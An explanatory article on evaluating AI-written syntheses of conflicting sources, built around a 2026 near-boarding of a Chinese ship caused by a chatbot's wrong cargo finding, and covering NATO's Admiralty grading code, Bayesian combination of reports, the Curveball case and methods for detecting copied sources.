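# How to judge AI reports that combine conflicting sources

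## What these systems do, and how one false report nearly led to a boarding

AI systems can now read hundreds of documents on a question and combine them into a single report. People use them for market research, literature reviews, news digests and military intelligence. The documents often disagree. Some are wrong or out of date, some copy one another, and some were written only so that an investigator would find them. People who rely on the report have to judge whether the system handled these problems well, usually without having seen the documents. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem with human writers for decades, and much of the vocabulary for judging AI reports comes from those agencies.

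### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated within the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells it in some detail. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) from government databases, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

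Commanders acted on the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined it more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation. Schuler (2026) observed in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format had apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

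All of this rests on people whom CNN did not name. Four of them described the plan to intercept the ship. Fewer reported the most dramatic details. In the CNN passages that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, two sources reported the boarding party, and one of those two and one other person reported the aircraft. The Pentagon did not answer CNN. A defense official told Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, only that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports, which neither confirms nor denies the story.

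CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so no outsider can say how far off the chatbot was. It may have misidentified an ordinary industrial part as a similar one with a nuclear use, or it may have invented the cargo outright, which is a different fault. CNN also could not establish which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or a government one. This may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of the commercial ones "wearing lipstick". If that is right, published experiments on commercial models are relevant to the government's tools too. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had occurred before, but it gives no details. The case is decent evidence that an error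 of this kind can travel a long way up a chain of command, but it is not evidence of how often such errors occur.

### Language models, retrieval and a few fixed terms

A chatbot of this sort runs on a language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict, fragment by fragment, how a text will continue. The model answers questions the same way. It cannot look up the source of a fact it absorbed in training, and it can produce a well-formed sentence whether or not anything supports it. Engineers call a confident but unsupported statement a hallucination.

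Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common remedy. Before the model answers, a search component finds the passages in a collection of documents that best match the question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes from those passages as well as its training. It can therefore use recent news, or files its developers never saw, and cite the document a statement came from. It also inherits any faults in the passages. The chatbot in the ship case probably worked this way, since it drew on government databases, but nobody has publicly described its design.

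Agencies use the term open-source intelligence (OSINT) when the collection holds only publicly or commercially available material, such as news sites, company registers, satellite images for sale and ship-tracking data. The term is unrelated to open-source software.

The following words have fixed meanings from here on. A *source* is the person, body, sensor or publication from which information comes. A *report* is one item of information from one source, such as a single intercept. A *synthesis* is the text that an AI system writes from many reports, so the analyst's "intelligence report" was, despite its name, a synthesis. A *claim* is one statement in a synthesis that someone can check separately, and its *provenance* is the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. Documents are in *conflict* over a claim when at least one supports it and at least one contradicts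 it.

### From documents to a synthesis

To produce a synthesis, a system fetches documents, extracts claims, weighs them, resolves conflicts, writes the text, and cites its sources. Some systems run these steps as separate stages and save the result of each. In many others, the model does everything after fetching in one pass and leaves no record of how it weighed the claims.

Press coverage of the ship story is a good example of what can get lost, because journalists processed a single CNN article in much the same way that AI research tools process their sources, and anyone can compare the results. Suppose a reader asks one of these tools how the US military discovered the mistake and how well supported the account is.

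**Fetching.** The search component ranks documents by how well they match the question and passes the top few to the model. If it misses a document, that document cannot influence the answer, and readers of the synthesis can't tell it is missing. In this example, the tool might easily return half a dozen retellings but not the original CNN report. Many systems also split documents into short passages before searching them, so a paragraph can reach the model without its headline, its date, or the words "CNN reported" from three lines earlier.

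**Extracting.** To compare documents, a system has to turn their sentences into claims, and qualifications are easily lost in the process. CNN's sources for the boarding party and the aircraft overlap, so there are three people in total behind the two details. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the aircraft detail to "the two other sources", which raises the total to four.

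AI summaries can also distort descriptions. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives a hypothetical example from an espionage investigation. A surveillance team records that a suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way up a one-way street and pulled over. An AI tool shortens this to say that the suspect drove "evasively", which replaces the observations with an inference about the driver's intentions and presents it as fact. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, wants the tool to keep the observed details, in quotation marks where possible. It may then add that such driving can indicate counter-surveillance, provided it cites a source that defines the term.

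Weighing sources means judging how much belief each one deserves and whether it adds anything to the others. CNN's article about the near-boarding relied on a handful of unnamed people, and Ynet, the Daily Beast, the Jerusalem Post and two shipping publications all drew on that article. A system that counts pages will find six publications in broad agreement. But two sources are *independent* only when neither copied the other and they did not both copy a third, so the retellings do not corroborate CNN.

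Weights also have to change when new information arrives. McMahon extends the driving example with a later surveillance report that the person at the wheel was not the suspect. A tool that has written "drove evasively" into its working notes then has to find every conclusion that relied on those words, which it may not be able to do if it kept the label and dropped the observations.

News reports conflict over who discovered that the intelligence was bad. According to CNN, officials "dug deeper" just before the operation and found out. The Jerusalem Post credits the discovery to a special operations command analyst, who was actually the person who made the mistake. A system can resolve this conflict by checking the CNN text, if it has fetched it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) contains a different kind of disagreement. In its one-line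 summary, an analyst misidentified the material, while in the article, from the news agency AFP, the chatbot did. Both can be right, since the analyst passed on the chatbot's error. A system that kept only one version would lose half of the explanation.

In either case the system can choose one version, blend the two, or set out both. If it chooses one without saying so, the reader never learns that another version existed. Beyond disclosure, McMahon requires the tool to offer a plausible alternative to its main judgment and to explain where the evidence, assumptions or analysis behind that alternative are weaker.

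CNN reported that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material. The Maritime Executive called the error a "hallucination" and wrote that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". That may be right, but CNN's wording leaves open whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread a real manifest line. The difference matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Checking the output against the documents would expose an invented cargo fairly quickly, but catching a plausible misreading might need somebody who knows the equipment.

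The analyst's second use of AI, for reformatting, also belongs at this stage. As far as anyone has disclosed, it introduced no new factual errors, but it made the text look like what Ynet describes as the kind of document that decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. McMahon's answer to this danger is to have the tool label which parts of its output are underlying information, which are assumptions, and which are judgment.

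**Citing.** Finally, the system attaches a document to each claim. The most obvious failure is citing a page that does not support the claim. A page can also support a claim that is wrong, as the Jerusalem Post would if cited for who discovered the error. McMahon sees replication as the purpose of a citation, so an analyst must be able to open the original material, compare it with the tool's output, and reach the same finding. The officials in the ship case did something like this by hand while planes were already in the air.

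### The standards that US analysts work to

McMahon took these requirements from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, which sets the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies. The directive grew out of the agencies' failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and their 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint assessment, which was wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, Congress passed a reform act that made the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, responsible for the integrity of analysis. ODNI issued the first version of *ICD 203* in June 2007. The directive requires analysis to be objective, free of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources,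 data and methods. They must express and explain their uncertainty, using a fixed scale of probability words. They must distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and they must analyse alternatives. Their work must be relevant to the customer and address the implications, argue clearly and logically, and explain whether a judgment has changed since last time. It must also be accurate and include visual information where that helps.

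Agencies do invoke these rules. In February 2026, the CIA's director ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised for falling short of tradecraft standards (CIA, 2026), though the complaint was also about political bias. But the rules address human analysts. McMahon notes that the directive does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis, and CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output.

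This gap helps explain how the ship report got so far. A commander who sees the standard format can normally assume that an analyst has graded the sources and considered other explanations. Software can now put a text in that format when nobody has done either.

### Who uses such systems

Several AI companies offer research agents to the public. The user types a question and some minutes later gets a long text with links, which the agent wrote from pages it found on the web. The user may be a student or a hospital administrator, and has no directive to follow.

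*U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) describes Sable Spear, a 2019 operation in which a contractor, Rhombus Power, traced the illicit trade in Chinese fentanyl, mostly from internet and dark-web data. Generative AI wrote the evidence summaries for possible criminal cases. The operation found twice as many companies engaged in illegal or suspicious trade as human analysts working alone had, and 400% more people. These figures don't show how many of the findings were later confirmed.

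By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a system that the CIA had built on models from several commercial providers. Osiris worked only on open-source data, writing annotated summaries and answering follow-up questions through a chatbot. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that analysts had to be able to establish "with absolute certainty" where information came from, and that people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend". He would not say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. Two years later a chatbot was combining classified intercepts with open data for an analyst at Special Operations Command. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes how Marines aboard ships in the Pacific also used the technology to sort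 foreign intelligence and look for local threats.

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also announced AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but said they would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) makes no stronger claim about the report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which credits Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was written "without human involvement". Neither Semafor nor Defense One names the report's subject or the model used, or indicates whether the report was right. Their descriptions could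 fit anything from a routine digest of foreign news to an assessment of another government's war plans.

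## Grading the source and the information separately

NATO forces use a two-character code to grade how far to trust a report before it goes into an assessment. A letter grades the source, and a number grades what the source said on this occasion. British naval intelligence devised the code around the time of the Second World War, and people still call it the Admiralty code.

The US Army's manual for human intelligence collectors defines the letters roughly like this:

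| Letter | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; has given valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has given some valid information in the past |
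| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a record of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for an evaluation |

The numbers have their own scale:

| Number | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it; logical; consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
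| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | Unconfirmed; possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; not logical; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for an evaluation |

Older Army documents call the number "accuracy", and NATO now calls it "credibility".

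The worst grade is E5, even though F and 6 come last in the tables. An E source has a bad record. A volunteer whom nobody has dealt with before gets an F because there is no record to judge, and may turn out to be excellent. Likewise, a 5 means that other information contradicts the report, while a 6 means that nobody can compare it with anything. Software that stores the letters as numbers from one to six will wrongly rank an unknown source below one with a bad record.

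### A B5 report from start to finish

Suppose a port worker has been telling an intelligence officer about ship movements for two years, and most of his reports have been confirmed. He now says that a freighter loaded centrifuge parts at his port on Tuesday night.

The grader first gives the man a B, because he has access to the quay and a good record with a few mistakes. The grader then has to disregard who the source is and judge how well the report fits with the other information. Nobody else has mentioned the cargo, the ship's tracking signal put it 300 miles out to sea that night, and the port has no known link to any nuclear program. The report therefore gets a 5 and goes forward as B5.

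An analyst who receives a B5 knows that a man who is normally right has said something that looks wrong, which a single middling grade would hide. He may have mistaken one ship for another, or somebody may have fed him a story. The tracking signal may also be misleading, since crews can switch it off or falsify it. Somebody can check each of these explanations. If a satellite photograph then shows the freighter at the quay on Tuesday, the letter stays a B and the number might improve to a 2, but not to a 1, because the photograph doesn't show what was in the crates. If the freighter was at sea, the number stays a 5, and a few more mistakes like it should lower the man's letter grade.

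### Whether graders keep the scales apart

Separate grading depends on graders ignoring the source when they choose the number. Baker, McKendry and Mace tested this for the US Army in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), using all the messages that two divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise. Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975) gives their main figures. Fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Of the ratings given, 87% were matched pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on down to F6), and 74% were B2.

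Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis for the Canadian defence department, suggested in 2019 that B2 is a comfortable grade to give. It marks the information as worth having, and the grader risks little blame if the report turns out to be wrong.

Matched grades don't prove that graders were careless. Reliable people mostly say true things, and when a grader has nothing else to go on, the source's record is the best guide to whether the report is true. The exercise may also have been too easy. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, noted that the scenarios for such exercises rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages, so many of those B2s may have been correct. Even so, a grade shared by three-quarters of the reports is not much help in choosing between them.

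Baker and Mace followed this up by having officers on an intelligence course grade reports for which the school had model answers. According to Samet, the officers' letter grades for the source differed from the school's about one time in seven, and their number grades for the information differed about half the time. This may be because a grader can more or less look up a source's record but has to weigh a report against everything else known on the subject. The Army also tried giving graders a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that led to a grade. Ringel and colleagues reported that it made graders neither faster nor more accurate, and concluded that intelligence staff did not have time for the rating scheme even with the chart.

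### What the grades mean to those who read them

A grade also has to mean the same thing to the analyst who receives it as to the person who gave it. Samet tested this on 37 Army captains near the end of a career course in military intelligence, 21 of whom had used the scales before. The captains did the same paper tasks twice, two weeks apart, and could consult the field manual's section on the scales.

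One task tested whether the captains saw the two scales as independent. They imagined that a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two ratings, and estimated the chance that the missing rating was a 1, a 2 and so on. Ten captains answered as the manual implied they should, and treated the remaining rating as no clue to the missing one. The other 27 expected the two to match. These 27 also treated an F, which means that a source's reliability cannot be judged, as a sign of a bad source. Given an F, they thought a 6 most likely, which is reasonable, but they put "improbable" at 21% and "confirmed" at only 9%.

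In another task the captains read two reports, one predicting an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y, and chose which was more likely to be right. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain favoured the letter most of the time in both sessions.

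The captains also put a probability on each grade. On average, they gave a report from an A source, with no number attached, an 86% chance of being true, and one from an E source 18%. The averages for the numbers ran from 93% for a 1 to 21% for a 5. But individual captains disagreed widely, with estimates ranging from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" (C) and "possibly true" (3). Two officers can therefore agree that a report is a C3 while one thinks it is probably wrong and the other thinks it has an 80% chance of being true.

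When both grades were present, one step down the number scale lowered the estimate by about 15 percentage points, and one step down the letter scale lowered it by about 7. The estimate for the port worker's B5 would have been 31%, compared with 21% for a 5 alone, so his good record would have raised it only a little.

The captains did agree well on the order of the grades. When Samet compared their rankings of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the average correlation between any two captains was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But much of this agreement follows from the scales themselves. The 25 combinations form 300 pairs, and in 200 of them one report is at least as good on both scales and better on one, so anybody who knows that A beats B and 1 beats 2 will put those in the same order. The captains could only really disagree about the other 100 pairs.

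More recent experiments have not settled whether clashing grades make readers less consistent. Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts who judged the same code twice gave more stable answers when its letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. Canadian defence researchers then repeated the test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, and did not confirm the result. The 2023 scoring rule tended to produce smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, which is where answers about A1 and E5 fall. Under a new rule, which is slightly biased the other way, answers were most stable for partial mismatches such as A3 and C1, both in the new data and when the researchers rescored the 2023 data.

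The same experiments only partly support the finding that the number dominates. When the 74 analysts rated how likely a report was to be accurate, they put E1 above A5, as Samet's captains would have. But they did not clearly distinguish A3 from C1, or C5 from E3. When asked how *trustworthy* the information was, they gave more weight to the letter in all three comparisons. So the weight a reader gives to each half of the code depends partly on the wording of the question.

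### Criticisms and repairs

A single letter grade per source is too coarse. The port worker may be excellent on which ships are in port and hopeless at recognising centrifuge parts, but he gets the same B for both. The definition also combines honesty with competence, although a liar and an honest person who is often wrong call for different precautions.

The number scale has a different problem, because it measures several things at once. A 1 depends on confirmation, the middle grades on plausibility, and a 5 on contradiction. A true report that nobody else can confirm can never get a 1. A false report can easily get one if several sources repeat the same mistake, so the value of a 1 depends on how well the grader checked that the confirming sources were independent. Samet asked what a grader should do when a few sources confirm one another on something highly improbable, and the code doesn't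 cover this case.

It is also unclear whether the number already takes the source into account. The manual tells graders to leave the source out, so the reader has to factor it in. But 24 of the 37 captains said they could not make the two judgments independently. If a source's good reputation improved the number, a reader who also gives weight to the letter counts that reputation twice. In their own estimates, the captains gave a report "confirmed by other sources" a 96% chance of being true if it came from an A source and 75% if it came from an E source. If other people really have confirmed something independently, it is hard to see why it should become so much less likely because an unreliable person said it too.

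Samet proposed replacing the pair with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known, including who said it. Agencies would still score each source over time, perhaps separately by subject, but mainly to manage collection and as a fallback when nothing else is known about a report. NATO analysts had already argued in 1970 that a numerical scale would work across languages and suit computers. But a rating of "70%" is only useful if about 70% of the reports given it turn out true, and Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting graders to be that accurate. A single number would also have left out what was interesting about the port worker's report.

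Other proposals keep two scales but change what they measure. Benjamin Icard's version rates the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, and describes each of the nine combinations. This at least distinguishes lying from honest error. Irwin and Mandel have written questions for graders to ask themselves, though the Army's experience with flow charts is a reason not to expect much from a checklist alone. Using several graders may help more. In an experiment on a related task, people scored finished intelligence reports against the US tradecraft standards. Individual scorers agreed poorly even after training, but the averages of small groups were consistent, and the researchers recommended using at least three scorers.

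The existing code has defenders, including most of the participants in Samet's study. When asked, more than 80% of the captains blamed problems with the scales on officers who could not apply them properly, rather than on the scales themselves. They rated the code a little better than "slightly adequate" at the start, and a little worse after seeing how widely their own group disagreed. The code is reasonable to defend because it takes only two characters, means roughly the same thing in every NATO army, and makes the grader at least consider the source and the content separately. It works tolerably for flagging reports that need a second look, like the B5, but the evidence for treating it as a measurement is much weaker.

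### Source grades in AI systems

A basic RAG system does not grade its sources, and a false passage can match a question perfectly. A developer who wants source grades can take them from a list, calculate them from each source's track record, or ask a language model for them.

**Lists.** Companies such as NewsGuard employ journalists to score news sites, and a system can look up the score for each page it fetches. This takes little work, and the same site gets the same grade every time. But a single letter per source is again too coarse. Wikipedia's editors, who keep their own list, address this by splitting some entries, so that *Rolling Stone* counts as generally reliable on music but generally unreliable for its politics coverage since 2011. Most of the web is on no list and so gets an F, which the developer has to decide how to handle. Leaving out every unlisted site treats unknown sources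 as bad, as Samet's captains did, and would lose a local newspaper or a specialist's blog that had the best information.

A list also grades publishers, which are often not the source. CNN may well deserve a B, but an outsider can only give an F to the unnamed sources for its story about the Chinese ship.

**Track records.** Samet's running score for each source took a lot of clerical work in 1975, but software can now keep one easily. The hard part is finding out which past reports were true. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rates sources without known correct answers, by comparing them with one another. It puts the same questions to each source, treats the majority answer as provisionally right, and gives more weight to the sources that agree with it. For a new question, it retrieves only from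 relevant, highly rated sources and takes a weighted vote among them. This gave better answers than ordinary RAG when the sources differed in reliability. But the method rewards agreement, so sites that copy one another will all earn high ratings, and a source will lose weight when it alone is right.

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) compared ratings of news outlets by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta with ratings by human experts. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings, which is moderate, and 0.79 with each other's. The larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, which is equivalent to grading it F (reliability cannot be judged), while the smaller ones made more mistakes. All nine favoured liberal outlets by default, and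 telling a model to answer as a supporter of one party strongly shifted its ratings in favour of that party's outlets. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.50 matters when trying to fix machine ratings by averaging several models, as one would with human graders. Averaging removes errors that differ from grader to grader. If the models agree with one another much more than with the experts, they share many of their departures from the experts, and averaging will leave those in place. The experts may be wrong in some of these cases, but a correlation can't show which.

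Once a system has grades, it can use them to exclude documents, to weight them, or to label them in the text that the model reads. Excluding documents is the crudest option. A rule that drops every source below C would discard an E1, which may be true, and keep a B5, which probably isn't. Weights can be applied in a vote, as in Hwang and colleagues' system, or inside the model, as in *CrAM* (Deng and colleagues, 2025), which reduces the attention that parts of the model give to documents with low credibility scores. This improved the model's answers when the retrieved documents included misinformation. With any of these methods, a confident wrong score will push the model towards the wrong document.

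The Army's results also suggest a precaution that takes little effort. When a prompt contains both a famous newspaper's name and a claim, the model may base one grade on the other, as the officers in the 1968 exercise seem to have done. A developer can hide the claim while the model grades the source, and hide the source's name while it checks the claim against other documents. A human grader can't forget who sent the report, but software can run the two steps separately. The developer can then count how many of the results are still B2.

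## Combining reports: independence, repetition and contradiction

A report can earn a 1 for its content only if independent sources confirm it, and graders often can't tell whether they do. Probability theory shows how much independence matters. The usual method for combining reports is Bayesian updating. An analyst starts with an estimate of how probable a claim is, then adjusts it for each report according to how much more probable that report would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

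### What three reports are worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a freighter is carrying centrifuge parts. Statisticians call this starting estimate the *prior*. A source then reports that the parts are on board. Sources like this one make such a report 80% of the time when the parts are there and 20% of the time when they aren't, so the report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

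The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the first number by 4, so three reports make the odds 64 to 9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which here is 64/73, or 88%.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 64% |
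| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| One report and two copies of it | 4 to 9 | 31% |

The copies add nothing because they would have appeared whether or not the original was true.

Usually the analyst only suspects copying. Suppose there is an even chance that all three reports come from one origin. If the claim is true, the chance of three matching reports is 0.8 with a shared origin and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 without one, which averages 0.656. If the claim is false, the chances are 0.2 and 0.008, which average 0.104. Together the reports are 0.656 / 0.104 = 6.3 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true become 6.3 to 9, a probability of 41%.

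The answer is lower than about 60%, the midpoint between 31% and 88%, because the agreement is itself evidence of copying. Copies always match, but independent sources that are wrong a fifth of the time will often disagree, so three matching reports raise the chance of a shared origin from 50% to 82%. If ten sources, instead of three, all report the parts, the probability of the claim is only 34%. Ten independent sources would all get it right only 11% of the time, so a shared origin is far more likely.

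Nobody really knows the 0.8 and the 0.2, and Samet's captains disagreed widely about such figures. The numbers also have to reflect how a report reached the analyst. The statistician Glenn Shafer (1992) explains this with an old puzzle in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed. Art asks a guard to name a prisoner who will go free, and the guard, who may not tell Art his own fate, names Carl. If Art simply crosses Carl off, his own risk rises from a third to a half. But it would have risen just as much if the guard had named Bob, so merely asking seems to have put Art in more danger. Art's mistake is to ignore the guard's rule never to name him. If the guard chooses at random when both Bob and Carl are safe, Art's risk stays at a third and Bob's rises to two thirds.

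Shafer warns that people who update on whatever information they receive, without a model of how it reaches them, may be open to manipulation by those who supply it. An AI system's search component also selects information, because it returns pages that match the query. A search for a ship's name and "nuclear components" will find pages that mention both, and may miss the port record that lists machine tools. Anyone who plants copies of a false story can exploit this.

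### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied heavily on the belief that Iraq made these weapons in mobile laboratories. The presidential commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) traced this belief almost entirely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up.

Curveball was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which largely kept American officers away from him. It passed its notes to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a "conduit" and did not check him. Analysts found his account technically plausible, and the October 2002 estimate described him as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". According to the commission, the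 writers apparently meant only that his reporting was plausible, but a lay reader would have taken this as a judgment on the man. The Admiralty code grades the two separately, with a number for the information and a letter for the source.

A hundred reports from one man can add detail, and may give him chances to contradict himself, but the odds should not be multiplied once for each report. If he is lying about the laboratories, all hundred are false. The commission found that in the president's daily briefing "a daily drumbeat of reports on the same topic" looked like confirmation even when every report came from the same source. The caveats also faded. In December 2000 the agencies wrote of "credible reporting from a single source" that they could not confirm. In an October 2001 report, also based on Curveball, the CIA judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological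 agents.

Three other people seemed to back him up, with one report each:

- An asylum seeker reported transportable facilities in June 2001. He took this back in October 2003, and Defense HUMINT never recalled the report.
- A source from the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile opposition group, said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July.
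- Another source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

The October estimate attributed the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". There was more than one source, but the phrase hid how much of the information came from Curveball. The sources may not even have been independent of one another. In work published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg pointed out that the INC had supplied two of the three extra defectors, and raised the possibility that Curveball had also been in contact with the group. The case doesn't depend on that possibility.

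Much of the other corroboration confirmed something irrelevant. Technical intelligence showed that some of the buildings Curveball described existed, but one CIA officer objected at the time that this established only that he had been there. According to a CIA memorandum of December 2002, US contractors had replicated his design and it worked. Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, reports Leitenberg's conclusion that the contractors apparently produced only drawings. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. After the invasion, troops found two suspicious trailers. When officials showed Curveball photographs, he recognised components like those he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

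Analysts gave contrary evidence much less weight. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile laboratories supposedly used. The analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

The analysts knew roughly how many reports came from each source, but others who needed this information did not have it. In late 2002, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service heard that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed other reporting supported the case. An AI system with decent provenance records could show the number of reports from each source next to the claim: about 100 from one man and one each from three others, one of them a known fabricator. If somebody withdrew a report, the system could also search for every synthesis that had used it.

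### Looking for copies

Curveball's reports at least carried his codename. Web pages often do not name the page they copied, so software has to infer it.

The simplest check compares wording. A program cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and counts how many runs two documents share. This catches reused press releases and news agency copy fairly well. It misses a thorough rewrite, which a language model can now produce in seconds, and it can wrongly flag two reporters who quoted the same speech at length.

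Timing can also help show whether one source is copying another. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that compare when sources update over time. If one site changes its casualty figure an hour after another, week after week, it is probably copying, unless both take their figures from the same ministry.

Shared errors are often the best clue to which source a report used. A site that repeats the Jerusalem Post's mistake about who discovered the error in the Chinese ship report probably used the Post and not CNN. The correct detail that officials stopped the operation is less helpful, because a site could have got it from CNN or any of the retellings.

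In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) turn this idea into a calculation. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copy source 3, and source 5 adds an error of its own. Wrong entries are in italics.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
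| Stonebraker | MIT | *Berkeley* | MIT | MIT | *MS* | MIT |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | *UWisc* | *UWisc* | *UWisc* | *UWisc* |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | *AT&T* | *BEA* | *BEA* | *BEA* | *BEA* |
| Halevy | Google | Google | *UW* | *UW* | *UW* | *UW* |

With only the first three sources, a vote gets four researchers right and ties on Carey. When the two copiers are added, the vote gives three wrong answers.

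Sources 3 and 4 agree on everything, including three errors. Each is right 40% of the time. Suppose every question has five possible wrong answers. Two independent sources of this quality would give the same wrong answer on about 7% of questions (0.6 × 0.6 / 5). If one copied 80% of its entries from the other, they would share a wrong answer on about 49%. Each shared error is therefore about seven times as probable under copying, and three together are over 300 times as probable. A shared correct answer is only about twice as probable under copying, because independent sources also agree when both are right. Sources 1 and 2 share three correct answers and no errors, and Dong and colleagues calculate a 92% chance that they are independent.

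It is harder to tell which source copied the other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) proposes comparing a source's accuracy on two sets of entries, those it shares with the other source and those it doesn't. A large difference suggests that the source copied the shared entries.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

To count shared errors, a program must identify which entries are wrong, and that depends on how reliable the sources are. Truth-discovery algorithms handle this circularity by repeated estimation. They start with a rough guess at each source's accuracy and use it to estimate which answers are true. They then use those answers to re-estimate each source's accuracy and how much the sources copy each other, and repeat both steps until the estimates stabilize.

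In Dong and colleagues' version, a source with accuracy *A* has a weight of *nA* / (1 − *A*), where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. This is the same likelihood ratio as in the freighter example, where an accuracy of 0.8 and one possible wrong answer gave 4. To find the probability of an answer, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the sources that gave it, then divides the product by the sum of the products for all possible answers.

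Suppose there are five possible wrong answers for Carey's employer, and sources 1, 2 and 3 are 97%, 60% and 40% accurate. Their weights are then 162, 7.5 and 3.3. The three answers that nobody gave have a weight of 1 each, so the probability of UCI, source 1's answer, is 162 / 175.5, or 92%. A source that probably copied gets only part of a vote, in proportion to the chance that it found the answer independently. Dong and colleagues reported that the full method improved accuracy significantly on a real data set.

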